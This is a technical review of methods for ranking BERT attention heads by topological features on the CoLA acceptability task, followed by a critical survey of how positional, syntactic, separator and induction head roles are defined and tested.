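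Most joint rankings of topological features use CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. It contains English sentences from linguistics publications, with the original authors' judgements of whether each is acceptable. The public part has 8,551 training sentences and 1,043 for evaluation. About 69% of the evaluation sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that always answers "acceptable" has about 69% accuracy. Papers therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

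### Correlation with the label

Cherniavskii and colleagues rank heads to save computing time. They score each head by the largest correlation between any of its features and the label over the training sentences. They then train linear classifiers on the features of the top $N$ heads for different values of $N$. Fewer than 40 of BERT's 144 heads are enough for what they call satisfactory MCC scores on CoLA.

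The ranking still scores each head separately, even though the classifier uses them all together. In the example above, heads 1 and 3 would tie for first, although one duplicates the other, and head 2 would come last, although perfect prediction requires it. A list of 40 heads chosen this way may therefore contain a lot of duplication, and another method might find a smaller set that performs as well. The score also uses only each head's best feature, so a head with ten moderately useful features ranks below a head with one slightly better feature and nine useless ones.

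### Principal components and Shapley values

Cherniavskii and colleagues deal with duplication more directly in another experiment. They fine-tune BERT, training it further on CoLA's labels, then standardise its topological features and apply principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with uncorrelated weighted sums, ordered by how much they vary across sentences. A logistic regression predicts acceptability from 100 of these components, and Shapley values divide its output among the components.

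The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it shares out the winnings of a team. For a classifier, the players are the input features. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $F$ is the set of all features, then feature $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average change in output from adding feature $j$, over all possible orders of adding the features. For a linear classifier with independent inputs, it reduces to $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average. Principal components are uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent, so two duplicate heads end up in the same component and are credited together.

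The importance of a component is the average absolute Shapley value over sentences. Six components lead the list (the numbering starts at zero, with the component that varies most):

| Component | Importance | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.179 | Average vertex degree, edge counts and component counts in the last layer |
| 7 | 0.601 | Cycle counts in the same last-layer heads |
| 9 | 0.442 | Distances to attention patterns in lower and middle layers |
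| 24 | 0.296 | Topological features in the first and last layers |
| 12 | 0.278 | Attention to the classification token and to the next token |
| 0 | 0.274 | Number of tokens |

Component 1 is more than five times as important as the next. If the values are in log-odds, as is usual for logistic regression, a shift of 3.179 multiplies or divides the odds of "acceptable" by about 24. Sentence length varies the most but contributes less than a tenth as much as component 1. Two components for attention to the full stop also vary a lot but have almost no effect on the answer.

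Keeping only component 1 gives an MCC of 0.609 on sentences from the same publications as the training data, compared with 0.632 for all 100 components. The loss is larger on sentences from other publications, from 0.558 to 0.482, and keeping the six components in the table recovers most of it, with 0.541. The last-layer signal therefore seems to generalize less well to new publications than the rest. The analysis does not explain why a classifier on the original features reaches 0.725 on the training publications, well above the 0.632 with principal components.

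At a given threshold, the average vertex degree in component 1 is proportional to the number of edges divided by the number of tokens, and adding an edge never increases the number of connected components. All three features therefore largely reflect how many attention weights exceed the threshold, that is, how concentrated the head's attention is, which can be measured without a barcode.

A re-test by AlMarri supports the same conclusion. A logistic regression on H0 barcode features from all 144 heads, without selecting among them, reached an MCC of 0.438 on CoLA sentences from publications not used in training. Replacing the barcodes with four simple statistics per head raised the MCC to 0.508. Two of the statistics, the entropy of attention and the average largest weight, measure how concentrated attention is. The other two are the weight on the token itself and the asymmetry of attention.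 The 95% interval for the difference (barcodes minus statistics) just includes zero (−0.140 to 0.001), so the statistics may not be better, but the barcodes show no advantage.

Component 1 also gives only a coarse location. It identifies a layer, but within that layer it combines heads whose counts rise and fall together, so its importance of 3.179 cannot be attributed to any individual head.

### The gradient score, step by step

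Perez and Reinauer score each attention head using a method inspired by Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of a picture that most influence an image classifier.

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task. For each sentence, turn every head's attention graph into two persistence images, one for H0 and one for H1. Each image has 50 × 5 pixels, which makes 72,000 numbers per sentence.
2. Train a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, to predict the label from these images.
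3. For one sentence, compute the gradient of the network's output logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) with respect to every pixel. The gradient shows how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Take absolute values, average them over the pixels of each image, and then average the results for the head's two images.
5. Repeat this for many sentences and average again.

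With $z(s)$ for the logit on sentence $s$ and $I_{h,k,p}$ for pixel $p$ of head $h$'s image in dimension $k$, the score of a head is

$$G_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{1}\;\frac{1}{250}\sum_{p=1}^{250}\left|\frac{\partial z(s)}{\partial I_{h,k,p}}\right|.$$

The absolute value matters because the gradients vary in sign and would partly cancel in a signed average. For the best heads, Perez and Reinauer find that brighter H0 pixels mostly push the output towards the sentence's true label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For acceptable sentences, the one exception is bars that end at distances between about 0.7 and 0.8, which push the output towards "unacceptable".

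A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a head, which is not always how much the head contributes. Take a classifier with output $10x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ varies by only 0.01 between sentences and $x_2$ varies by 1. The gradient ranks $x_1$ ten times higher, even though $x_1$ moves the output by only 0.1 and $x_2$ moves it by 1. A Shapley value would reverse the ranking, because it multiplies the weight by the actual deviation. Also, if the network spreads its reliance over several similar heads, each gets a modest score even when the group as a whole is indispensable.

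The 30 top-ranked heads hardly change with the number of sentences used to compute the scores, and the best heads are almost the same for different ways of symmetrising the attention matrix. The best heads are mostly in the late layers, and the top three attend mainly to the separator.

### Keeping the best heads, and removing them

A score of this kind is only a hypothesis about where the information lies, so Perez and Reinauer test it by training new classifiers on images from the highest-ranked heads alone. In a separate experiment, they remove the highest-ranked heads and train on the rest. The accuracies below are for BERT fine-tuned for four epochs (passes through the training data), with the maximum as the symmetrising function. The classifier that uses all 144 heads has an accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 80.6% for BERT itself.

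| Number of top heads | Classifier sees only these | Classifier sees all except these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| 30 | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 70 | 81.3% | 30.9% |

Two heads out of 144 do at least as well as the full set, and one head alone is ten points above the 69% accuracy from always answering "acceptable". The same pattern appears with other filtrations. When triangles are filled in, two heads give 81.7% and all 144 give 81.5%. The number of heads needed varies somewhat with the construction. With the minimum as the symmetrising function, two heads give 80.0% and the full set gives 81.5%.

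The table gives less support to the idea that dropping heads *improves* the classifier. The rise from 81.2% to 82.4% with 30 heads is about 13 of 1,043 sentences. Accuracy on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and 30 is the best of eight head counts tested on the same sentences. Accuracy also goes up and down without a trend as the number of heads changes, and is higher with two heads than with ten. CoLA's sentences are not fully independent, since many come from the same publication. AlMarri measured the effect of this on BERT's MCC of 0.545 for unfamiliar publications. Resampling sentences gives an interval of 0.464 to 0.623, while resampling whole publications gives 0.290 to 0.673. The wider interval is rough because that part of the data has only six publications, but differences of a point or so between head counts are still weak evidence.

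The last row on the right more likely reflects a failure of training than a loss of information. An accuracy of 30.9% with an MCC of zero means that the classifier labeled every sentence unacceptable, but a classifier that had found no signal would score higher by labeling every sentence acceptable. Perez and Reinauer removed the same heads in five settings. With 70 heads removed, the classifier failed in this way in three of them. In the other two, it reached 81.2% and 81.9% accuracy with the remaining 74 heads, close to the results with all heads.

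Let $A(S)$ be the accuracy of a classifier trained on the heads in $S$, let $H$ be the set of all heads, and let $\varepsilon$ be a drop in accuracy small enough to ignore.

- $S$ is sufficient if $A(S) \ge A(H) - \varepsilon$: these heads do the job without the others.
- $S$ is necessary if $A(H \setminus S) < A(H) - \varepsilon$: the others can't do the job without these heads.
- $S$ is replaceable if it is sufficient and the remaining heads are sufficient too.

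If we ignore losses of up to one percentage point, the ten best heads are sufficient, because they reach 81.0% on their own. They are not necessary, because the other 134 heads reach 80.9%. They are therefore replaceable, as are the best two, three, five and thirty. Perez and Reinauer also conclude that the high-scoring heads are not necessary, since the classifier performs about as well without them. In the toy example, head 1 and its copy are each replaceable because either can be removed, but removing both destroys the signal.

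These results describe the information available to a newly trained classifier, so they don't show which heads the *original* classifier relied on. Blanking out the ten best heads' images without retraining might reduce accuracy sharply, because the classifier couldn't learn to get the same information from the other heads' images. Neither experiment changes BERT itself, which still computes all 144 heads.

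Perez and Reinauer report no control with randomly chosen heads, so the left-hand column shows that a few heads are enough but not that the gradient score is needed to find them. Ten heads drawn at random might also score about 81%. The success of the 74 lowest-ranked heads makes this plausible, though 74 heads are many more than ten. So does the finding by Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), which Perez and Reinauer cite, that even BERT's worst-performing subnetwork remained highly trainable. The control would take little compute. It would involve training a classifier on each of, say, a hundred random sets of ten heads and seeing where the selected set falls in the distribution of scores. Drawing some of the sets only from the late layers would also show whether the score picks out particular heads or merely the late layers.

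### Heads ranked for one task and used on another

If high-ranked heads carried some general property of text, a ranking from one task should also work for others. Perez and Reinauer tested this on three more datasets: IMDB (film reviews labelled positive or negative), SST2 (shorter passages from film reviews, with the same labels) and a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not.

| Task | Ten heads ranked on CoLA | Ten heads ranked on the task itself | Five heads ranked on CoLA | Five heads ranked on the task itself |
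|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 70.7% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| SST2 | 88.3% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 89.5% |
| Spam | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On IMDB, the choice of ranking appears to matter a great deal, with an 18-point gap for ten heads. Perez and Reinauer conclude that tasks do not share high-scoring heads and that one has to rank the heads again for each dataset. Their figures for the other two tasks are more mixed. Ten heads chosen for CoLA lose less than a point on SST2 and on spam, and the spam classifier does better with the top five heads from CoLA than with its own top five.

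The comparison also changes the network along with the heads. For the columns ranked on CoLA, Perez and Reinauer used an architecture tuned on CoLA, while for the others they used one tuned on the task in question. The CoLA network has three convolutional layers and the IMDB network has two, and their learning rates differ by a factor of eight. With all 144 heads and the usual symmetrising function, this changes the IMDB score by only about a point. But when they symmetrise by multiplying the two weights, again with all the heads, the CoLA architecture scores 54.2% on IMDB and the IMDB architecture scores 77.0%. A mismatched architecture can therefore lower the score by 23 points on its own, more than the gap between the two rankings. Separating the causes would require two further runs, one with CoLA's heads in the IMDB network and one with IMDB's heads in the CoLA network.

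BERT also differs between the tasks, because Perez and Reinauer fine-tune a separate copy for each one. "The same head" means the same position in the same layer. The weights at that position have changed differently in the copies trained on film reviews and on acceptability, so a difference in rank may come from the training rather than from the demands of the task. The texts also differ in length, averaging 11 tokens in CoLA and 88 in IMDB.

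### Fine-tuning and the late layers

Rankings by Shapley values, gradients and classifier weights all point to the late layers of a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. The ranking by weights comes from Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023). Their paper, *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, used topological features of fine-tuned models to judge English sentences from CoLA and Russian sentences from a similar corpus, RuCoLA. The classifier is also a logistic regression on principal components. The product $C^{T}w$ gives a weight for every original feature, where $C$ is the matrix that turns features into components and $w$ holds the component weights. A head's importance is the number of its features that count as important.

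Proskurina and colleagues apply this separately to correct and incorrect predictions. "Agreeing" heads contribute most to correct predictions, and "disagreeing" heads contribute most to incorrect ones. For English BERT, the agreeing heads lie mostly in the last two layers, and the average vertex degree is the most discriminating feature, much as in component 1 above. For Russian BERT, they lie in the middle and higher layers. The two groups hardly overlap, apart from one head in the last layer of each model. In both languages, heads in the middle layers matter more for detecting errors of syntax and word form than they do overall, so the location of the important heads varies with the kind of error even within a single classifier.

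The same study measures how much fine-tuning changes each layer. For every topological feature of every head, Proskurina and colleagues compare the values before and after fine-tuning across sentences, using a correlation distance, and average the results:

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} D_{\text{corr}}\!\left(V^{h}_{f,\text{tuned}},\,V^{h}_{f,\text{frozen}}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $F$ is the number of features and $V$ lists one feature's values for all the sentences. A correlation distance ignores changes that shift or stretch all the values alike, so $D$ grows only when fine-tuning alters how sentences compare. The marked changes occur in the last four layers in English BERT, while in Russian BERT the changes grow steadily from the bottom layer to the top. So in both languages, the important heads are roughly where fine-tuning has changed the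 attention graphs most.

The rankings may therefore reflect the effects of fine-tuning more than any knowledge of grammar BERT had before, since fine-tuning uses the same labels that the topological classifier predicts. In the experiments of Cherniavskii and colleagues, topological features of a frozen BERT give an MCC of 0.420 on CoLA for both familiar and unfamiliar publications. After fine-tuning, they give 0.725 for familiar publications and 0.565 for unfamiliar ones, so much of the signal in the fine-tuned model is new. When the same researchers tested a frozen BERT on BLiMP, the best heads for individual phenomena came from layers 3, 6 to 9 and 11, and the best overall came from layer 8. That test used a different feature and different sentences, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the last layer is special before fine-tuning.

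The topological classifier could even be recovering BERT's own prediction. In Perez and Reinauer's experiments, its accuracy is 81.2%, 83.0% and 83.3% after 4, 10 and 20 epochs, close to BERT's 80.8%, 82.2% and 83.3%. Their test with adversarial attacks doesn't settle whether it is. They took 89 film-review passages from SST2 with small changes of wording that reverse BERT's answer. The topological classifier kept its own answer in 46 of them, compared with 39 when it used only the ten best heads and 52 when it used three. But an attack of this type normally stops as soon as the answer flips, which leaves BERT nearly undecided, so a classifier that recovered BERT's prediction with some noise would also flip about half the time.

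The usual BERT classifier computes its output from the classification token's final vector alone. In layer 12, only the classification token's row of the attention matrix affects that vector. But the edge and component counts in component 1, the most important topological component, cover every row. In a sentence of eleven tokens, ten of the eleven rows behind that component therefore cannot influence the output. They can still predict it, since all rows come from the same fine-tuned query and key matrices.

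Computing the same rankings for a frozen model would check this directly. Sets of heads that remained sufficient there would be more likely to carry grammatical information that BERT learned from ordinary text.

### Joint rankings in larger models

Work on larger models has used topological features mainly to detect hallucinations, and it rarely measures how much each head contributes to a classifier that uses them all. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes several detectors built on attention maps. One of them, LapEigvals, uses spectral features of a graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the attention graph. Bazarova and colleagues criticise LapEigvals and some other earlier detectors for treating all heads as equally important, but their own detector, TOHA, ranks heads by evaluating each one separately.

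Jalilifard and colleagues come closer to a joint ranking. They train a linear probe on their attention-graph features, and it consistently outperforms strong baselines, including those that use attention and those that compare several responses. One could add up the probe's weights for each head, as Proskurina and colleagues did for BERT. But the maps of individual heads that Jalilifard and colleagues published come from testing one head at a time.

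Ranking heads jointly is harder in larger models and takes more compute. With ten features per head, BERT-base gives 1,440 inputs, Mistral-7B gives 10,240 and Qwen3-32B gives 40,960. Hallucination datasets often have only hundreds or a few thousand labelled responses. When there are many more inputs than examples, very different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and the ranking may depend mostly on the training method's penalty on large weights. Repeating the ranking on different halves of the data would show how much of it is stable.

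No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the gradient or Shapley ranking to barcode features of a large decoder model, or to have published both a test that keeps only the top heads and one that removes them. We therefore don't know whether such models have the redundancy seen in BERT, where the ten best heads and the other 134 classify sentences about equally well.

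## Head roles and the tests that define them

Bazarova and colleagues found that many of their hallucination-detecting heads were copying heads, and the three heads that Perez and Reinauer rank highest attend mainly to the separator. Checking such claims requires knowing what makes a head a copying head or a separator head. In practice, a role consists of a description and a test, which computes a number from the head on some text and compares it with a threshold. The positional, syntactic, separator and induction roles come up repeatedly, but their tests are less settled than one might expect from their names.

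### Positional heads

A positional head attends to the token at a fixed offset, such as one token back. In "The girl fed the small dog", a previous-token head links "dog" to "small" and "small" to "the", and it would do the same with any other words in those places.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In the translation model they studied, whose encoder has six layers of eight heads, that position was in practice always the previous or next token. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues instead averaged the attention weights over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They found four BERT heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, that put more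 than half on the next token.

A head can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it always gives 0.3 to the previous token and less to every other token, it passes the 90% test but fails the 50% test. If it gives 0.95 to the previous token for 60% of tokens and nothing for the rest, its average is 0.57, so it passes the 50% test but fails the 90% test. The translation heads clearly pass both. Their largest weight averages more than 0.8 and is at the favoured offset for at least 90% of tokens, so that offset receives at least 0.7 on average.

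### Syntactic heads

A syntactic head links words that stand in a particular grammatical relation. In "The girl fed the small dog", "dog" is the direct object of "fed", which is three places back. In "The girl fed the dog", the verb is two places back. A head that links direct objects to their verbs attends from "dog" to "fed" in both sentences, but a head that always attends two places back does so only in the second.

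Let $P_r$ be the pairs $(i,j)$ in which word $i$ stands in relation $r$ to word $j$. The head's accuracy and the score of the best fixed offset are

$$\text{acc}_r = \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_r}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_k w_{ik}=j\bigr], \qquad \text{base}_r = \max_d \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_r}\mathbf{1}[\,j=i+d\,].$$

Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than the baseline. Clark and colleagues report both numbers without a threshold, using newspaper sentences annotated with grammatical relations. They ignore the weight on BERT's two markers, so a head can pass even if most of its attention goes to the separator. These are some of their results for the best head on each relation:

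| Relation | Layer, head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | 8, 10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner to noun | 8, 11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Subject to verb | 8, 2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Adverb to the word it modifies | 7, 6 | 48.8% | 40.2% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4, 10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Particle to verb ("give *up*") | 6, 7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |

The direct-object head is more than twice as accurate as any rule that picks the word at a fixed offset. The noun-compound head is right 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word is almost as accurate. The particle head is almost perfect, but its baseline is already above 90%, so no head could beat it by ten percentage points.

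"At least 10% higher" could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. Clark and colleagues list 14 relations. The best head beats the baseline by at least ten points for eight of them, and by at least a tenth of the baseline for eleven. The heads for adverbs, adjectives and auxiliary verbs count as syntactic only under the second reading.

No single head does well on all relations. One head links mentions of the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. It picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main word of each mention and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

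Training data also affects these scores. When Voita and colleagues trained their English–Russian model on film subtitles, its best head for this task found a verb's subject with 77% accuracy, against a baseline of 45%. In a model trained on a standard translation corpus, the figures were 45% and 35%. They suggest that subtitles contain more first- and second-person verbs, which makes subject-verb agreement more important for translation, but they did not test this.

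### Roles that survive pruning

To find these roles, Voita and colleagues first estimated how much each head contributed to the model's predictions by tracing the score of each predicted word backwards through the network. They then looked mostly at the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads. Besides positional and syntactic heads, they found a first-layer head that points to rare words. In the subtitle model, it chose the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of the 500 most common tokens. Voita and colleagues searched mainly among important heads, so we would expect the roles they found to belong to important heads.

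Pruning gives more independent evidence. Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ and went on training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates, and training determines which ones. With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, the English–Russian model scored 0.15 BLEU points below the full model, which scored about 30. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. In the subtitle model, each identified role still had at least one head when 17 heads remained.

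When even fewer heads remained, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations too. A role can therefore move from one head to another as training continues, and a label found before fine-tuning may be wrong afterwards. This matters for topological rankings because many come from fine-tuned models, while some of the best-known role labels come from BERT as first released.

### Separator heads and the five pattern classes

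A separator head attends to the separator or to punctuation. In the example sentence, "girl", "fed" and "dog" would all put most of their weight on the full stop or on the marker after it. If $D$ is the set of these tokens, the head's separator share is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in D} w_{ij},$$

and a head with uniform attention would have a share of $|D|/n$. Most of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so uniform attention would give the separators 1/64, or 1.6%. In layers 6 to 10 they receive more than half of all attention. Heads in the early layers favour the classification token, and heads in the last layers favour full stops and commas. (One common reading is that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to do.)

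Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted whole attention matrices by their appearance:

- vertical: most tokens attend to the same few tokens, nearly always the markers;
- diagonal: tokens attend to the previous or next token;
- vertical and diagonal: a mixture of both;
- block: in a text made of two sentences, each sentence attends within itself;
- heterogeneous: everything else.

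Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention matrices by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). They then ran the classifier on up to 1,000 texts for each of several language tasks. The share of matrices it classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task. They treat this share as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond adjacency and separators.

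The classifier labels one head on one text, so a head can change class between texts. It also can't separate syntax from position. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects, the candidates had diagonal matrices, because the two words are often next to each other in English. The fixed-offset baseline addresses this problem.

To look for semantic links, they took 473 short sentences with annotated roles, such as the buyer in a purchase, and kept only links between words at least two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average scores of 0.201 and 0.209, which they describe as above the 99th percentile for all heads. But 1% of 144 is 1.44, so the top one or two heads in any such ranking will be above that percentile. A comparison with unrelated word pairs at the same distances would have been more informative.

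Heads that survive pruning should have more heterogeneous matrices if these matrices reflect linguistic functions and heads with such functions tend to survive. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested this for BERT in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) and found a correlation of 0.015 between surviving and having heterogeneous patterns. So either the heterogeneous class is a poor indicator of linguistic function, or the result from the translation model does not carry over to BERT.

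### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Given "lamp seven green fork lamp", it attends from the second "lamp" to "seven", the token that followed "lamp" the first time, and makes "seven" a more likely next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, where the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that a head can't pass the test through ordinary word associations. In normal text, a head might attend from "San" to an earlier "Francisco" because the two words often appear together.

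The usual induction score measures only prefix matching. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeat a block of $N = 1000$ tokens once and compute

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} w_{i,\,i-N+1}.$$

If the four-token block "lamp seven green fork" is repeated, the second "lamp" is token 5, and its target is token 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which is "seven". The second "seven" should attend to "green", and the second "green" to "fork". If those three weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is their average, 0.6. The score excludes the second "fork" because no token follows "fork" within the first block. For blocks of 1,000 tokens, a decoder head with uniform attention would score about 0.0007.

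The average scores that Bajaj and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with this formula. For four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they report means between 0.26 and 0.54, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.14, and note that most heads within a model have similar scores. Taken literally, these scores mean that a typical head in Mistral-7B puts half of its attention on a single token among more than a thousand. That would leave little attention for any other role, and it conflicts with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads form a clear subset. The scores may still rank heads correctly, but it would not be safe to apply a threshold from another paper to them.

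Olsson and colleagues studied 34 decoder models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They never appeared in ordinary single-layer models, because induction requires two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. In the phrase "lamp seven", for example, the vector for "seven" then contains information about "lamp". When "lamp" appears again, an induction head in a later layer can use that information to find "seven". An induction head therefore usually depends on a positional head, and the two have different attention patterns although they serve the same function.

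A replication published with the paper tested how complete these descriptions are. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head these patterns recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Including matches on the two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

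### Where a head attends and what it writes

Positional, syntactic and separator tests use only the attention matrix, which depends on the query and key matrices (the QK circuit). What a head adds to a token's vector depends on the value matrix and an output matrix that converts the result back to the model's full width (the OV circuit). Two heads can therefore attend to the same tokens but add quite different vectors.

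The two properties of induction heads fall on opposite sides of this divide, since prefix matching belongs to QK and copying to OV. Olsson and colleagues report both scores for three heads in their largest model:

| What the head does on ordinary examples | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Attends to the matching word in a translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
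| Matches lines that follow the same pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copier but a much lower copying score. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads have high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. They attend to the token that followed the current one last time, so a test based on attention alone would classify them as induction heads, but they make that token less likely.

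*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that is fuzzy in deciding where to attend but literal in what it copies. In a rhyming poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so this isn't ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of features, which are directions in the model's vectors with a recognisable meaning. The strongest pair joined an "-ea" sound at the end of the current line to a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, just as a literal induction head would.

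A token-based induction score largely misses heads like this, as Luger and colleagues also point out. They compute their version on ordinary text, so it can rank heads differently from the score of the same name computed on repeated random tokens.

Other heads copy whole words when a word consists of several tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, call them concept induction heads and identify them by what they write. Take "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". A second prompt has the same ending but a different first half, so the model has no reason to expect "ax". Feucht and colleagues take one head's output from the first prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the second.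 The concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the word's second piece:

$$C_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\Bigl[P(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{second prompt unchanged})\Bigr].$$

The head wrote its output before the model processed the final "w", so if that output makes "ax" more likely, it probably contained information about the whole word. To measure ordinary token induction, Feucht and colleagues ran the same procedure with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated in the four models they studied, and ablating the two groups of heads damages different copying tasks.

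They then checked whether attention alone would have found the same heads. Token copiers should attend to the next token to be copied, and concept copiers to the last token of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between copying score and attention score was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying, so a linear fit on the attention score would account for about 40% of the variation in token-copying scores and 19% in concept-copying scores. Some heads also belong to both groups. For example, the third-strongest token copier also attends considerably to the ends of words.

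### Heads with several roles

In *The heads hypothesis* (2021), Pande and colleagues systematically tested how head roles overlap. For each role, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given word, and used a statistical test to decide whether a head favours those tokens. The roles are local (nearby tokens), syntactic, block and delimiter. Because they tested each role separately, a head can have any number of them.

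Across four language tasks, an average of 73% of BERT's heads were delimiter heads. On average, 71% of syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42% to 89% depending on the task. Block heads hardly overlapped with syntactic or local ones. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the results suggest that heads with several roles lie in BERT's middle layers, while later layers are more task-specific.

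The overlap between local and syntactic heads comes partly from the test used to define them. Pande and colleagues observe that a head attending to nearby words inevitably attends to grammatically related ones too. Under the fixed-offset rule, a purely positional head could at best match the baseline, so it would never count as syntactic.

The share of delimiter heads also affects how to interpret topological rankings. If 73% of heads have this role, three heads drawn at random would all have it about 40% of the time. Finding that a ranking's top three heads attend to the separator is then weak evidence that the ranking has picked out unusual heads. Perez and Reinauer may have used a stricter standard when they described their top heads, but they don't give a threshold for comparison.

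Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three roles that have little in common. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two pieces of a year, such as "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The description "joins the pieces of years" is still too broad, because the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

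### How the text and the measure change the label

Another head in the same study shows how much a role can depend on the test sentences. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one of them does not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. However, some of the ordinary passages where the head is most active have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from the same region. The 98% result covers only one kind of sentence and doesn't measure how much of the head's work the role describes, though by most standards it would be enough to settle the role.

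A head's label can also depend on how attention is measured, even on the same text, because attention weights capture only part of a head's effect. Suppose a head attends from a word to the separator with weight 0.8 and to the previous word with weight 0.2, but the separator's value vector has length 0.1 and the previous word's has length 1. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gives 0.08 and 0.2, or 0.29 and 0.71 after rescaling to sum to one. The head therefore counts as a separator head under the raw weights but as a previous-token head under the adjusted ones. Feucht and colleagues use adjusted weights for all their attention scores, whereas the attention graphs in topological work use raw weights.

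In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, the same adjustment increased the share of diagonal patterns and reduced the share of mixed ones. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removes the part of the attention matrix that has no effect on the head's output. This lowers the share of vertical patterns and raises the shares of block and diagonal ones. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measures how much each word of the original input contributes to the result, and finds a more drastic change. Vertical and diagonal patterns fade, because by the later layers each token's vector already mixes information from many words. Block patterns remain visible, but only up to layer 4.

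## What a barcode can say about a head's role

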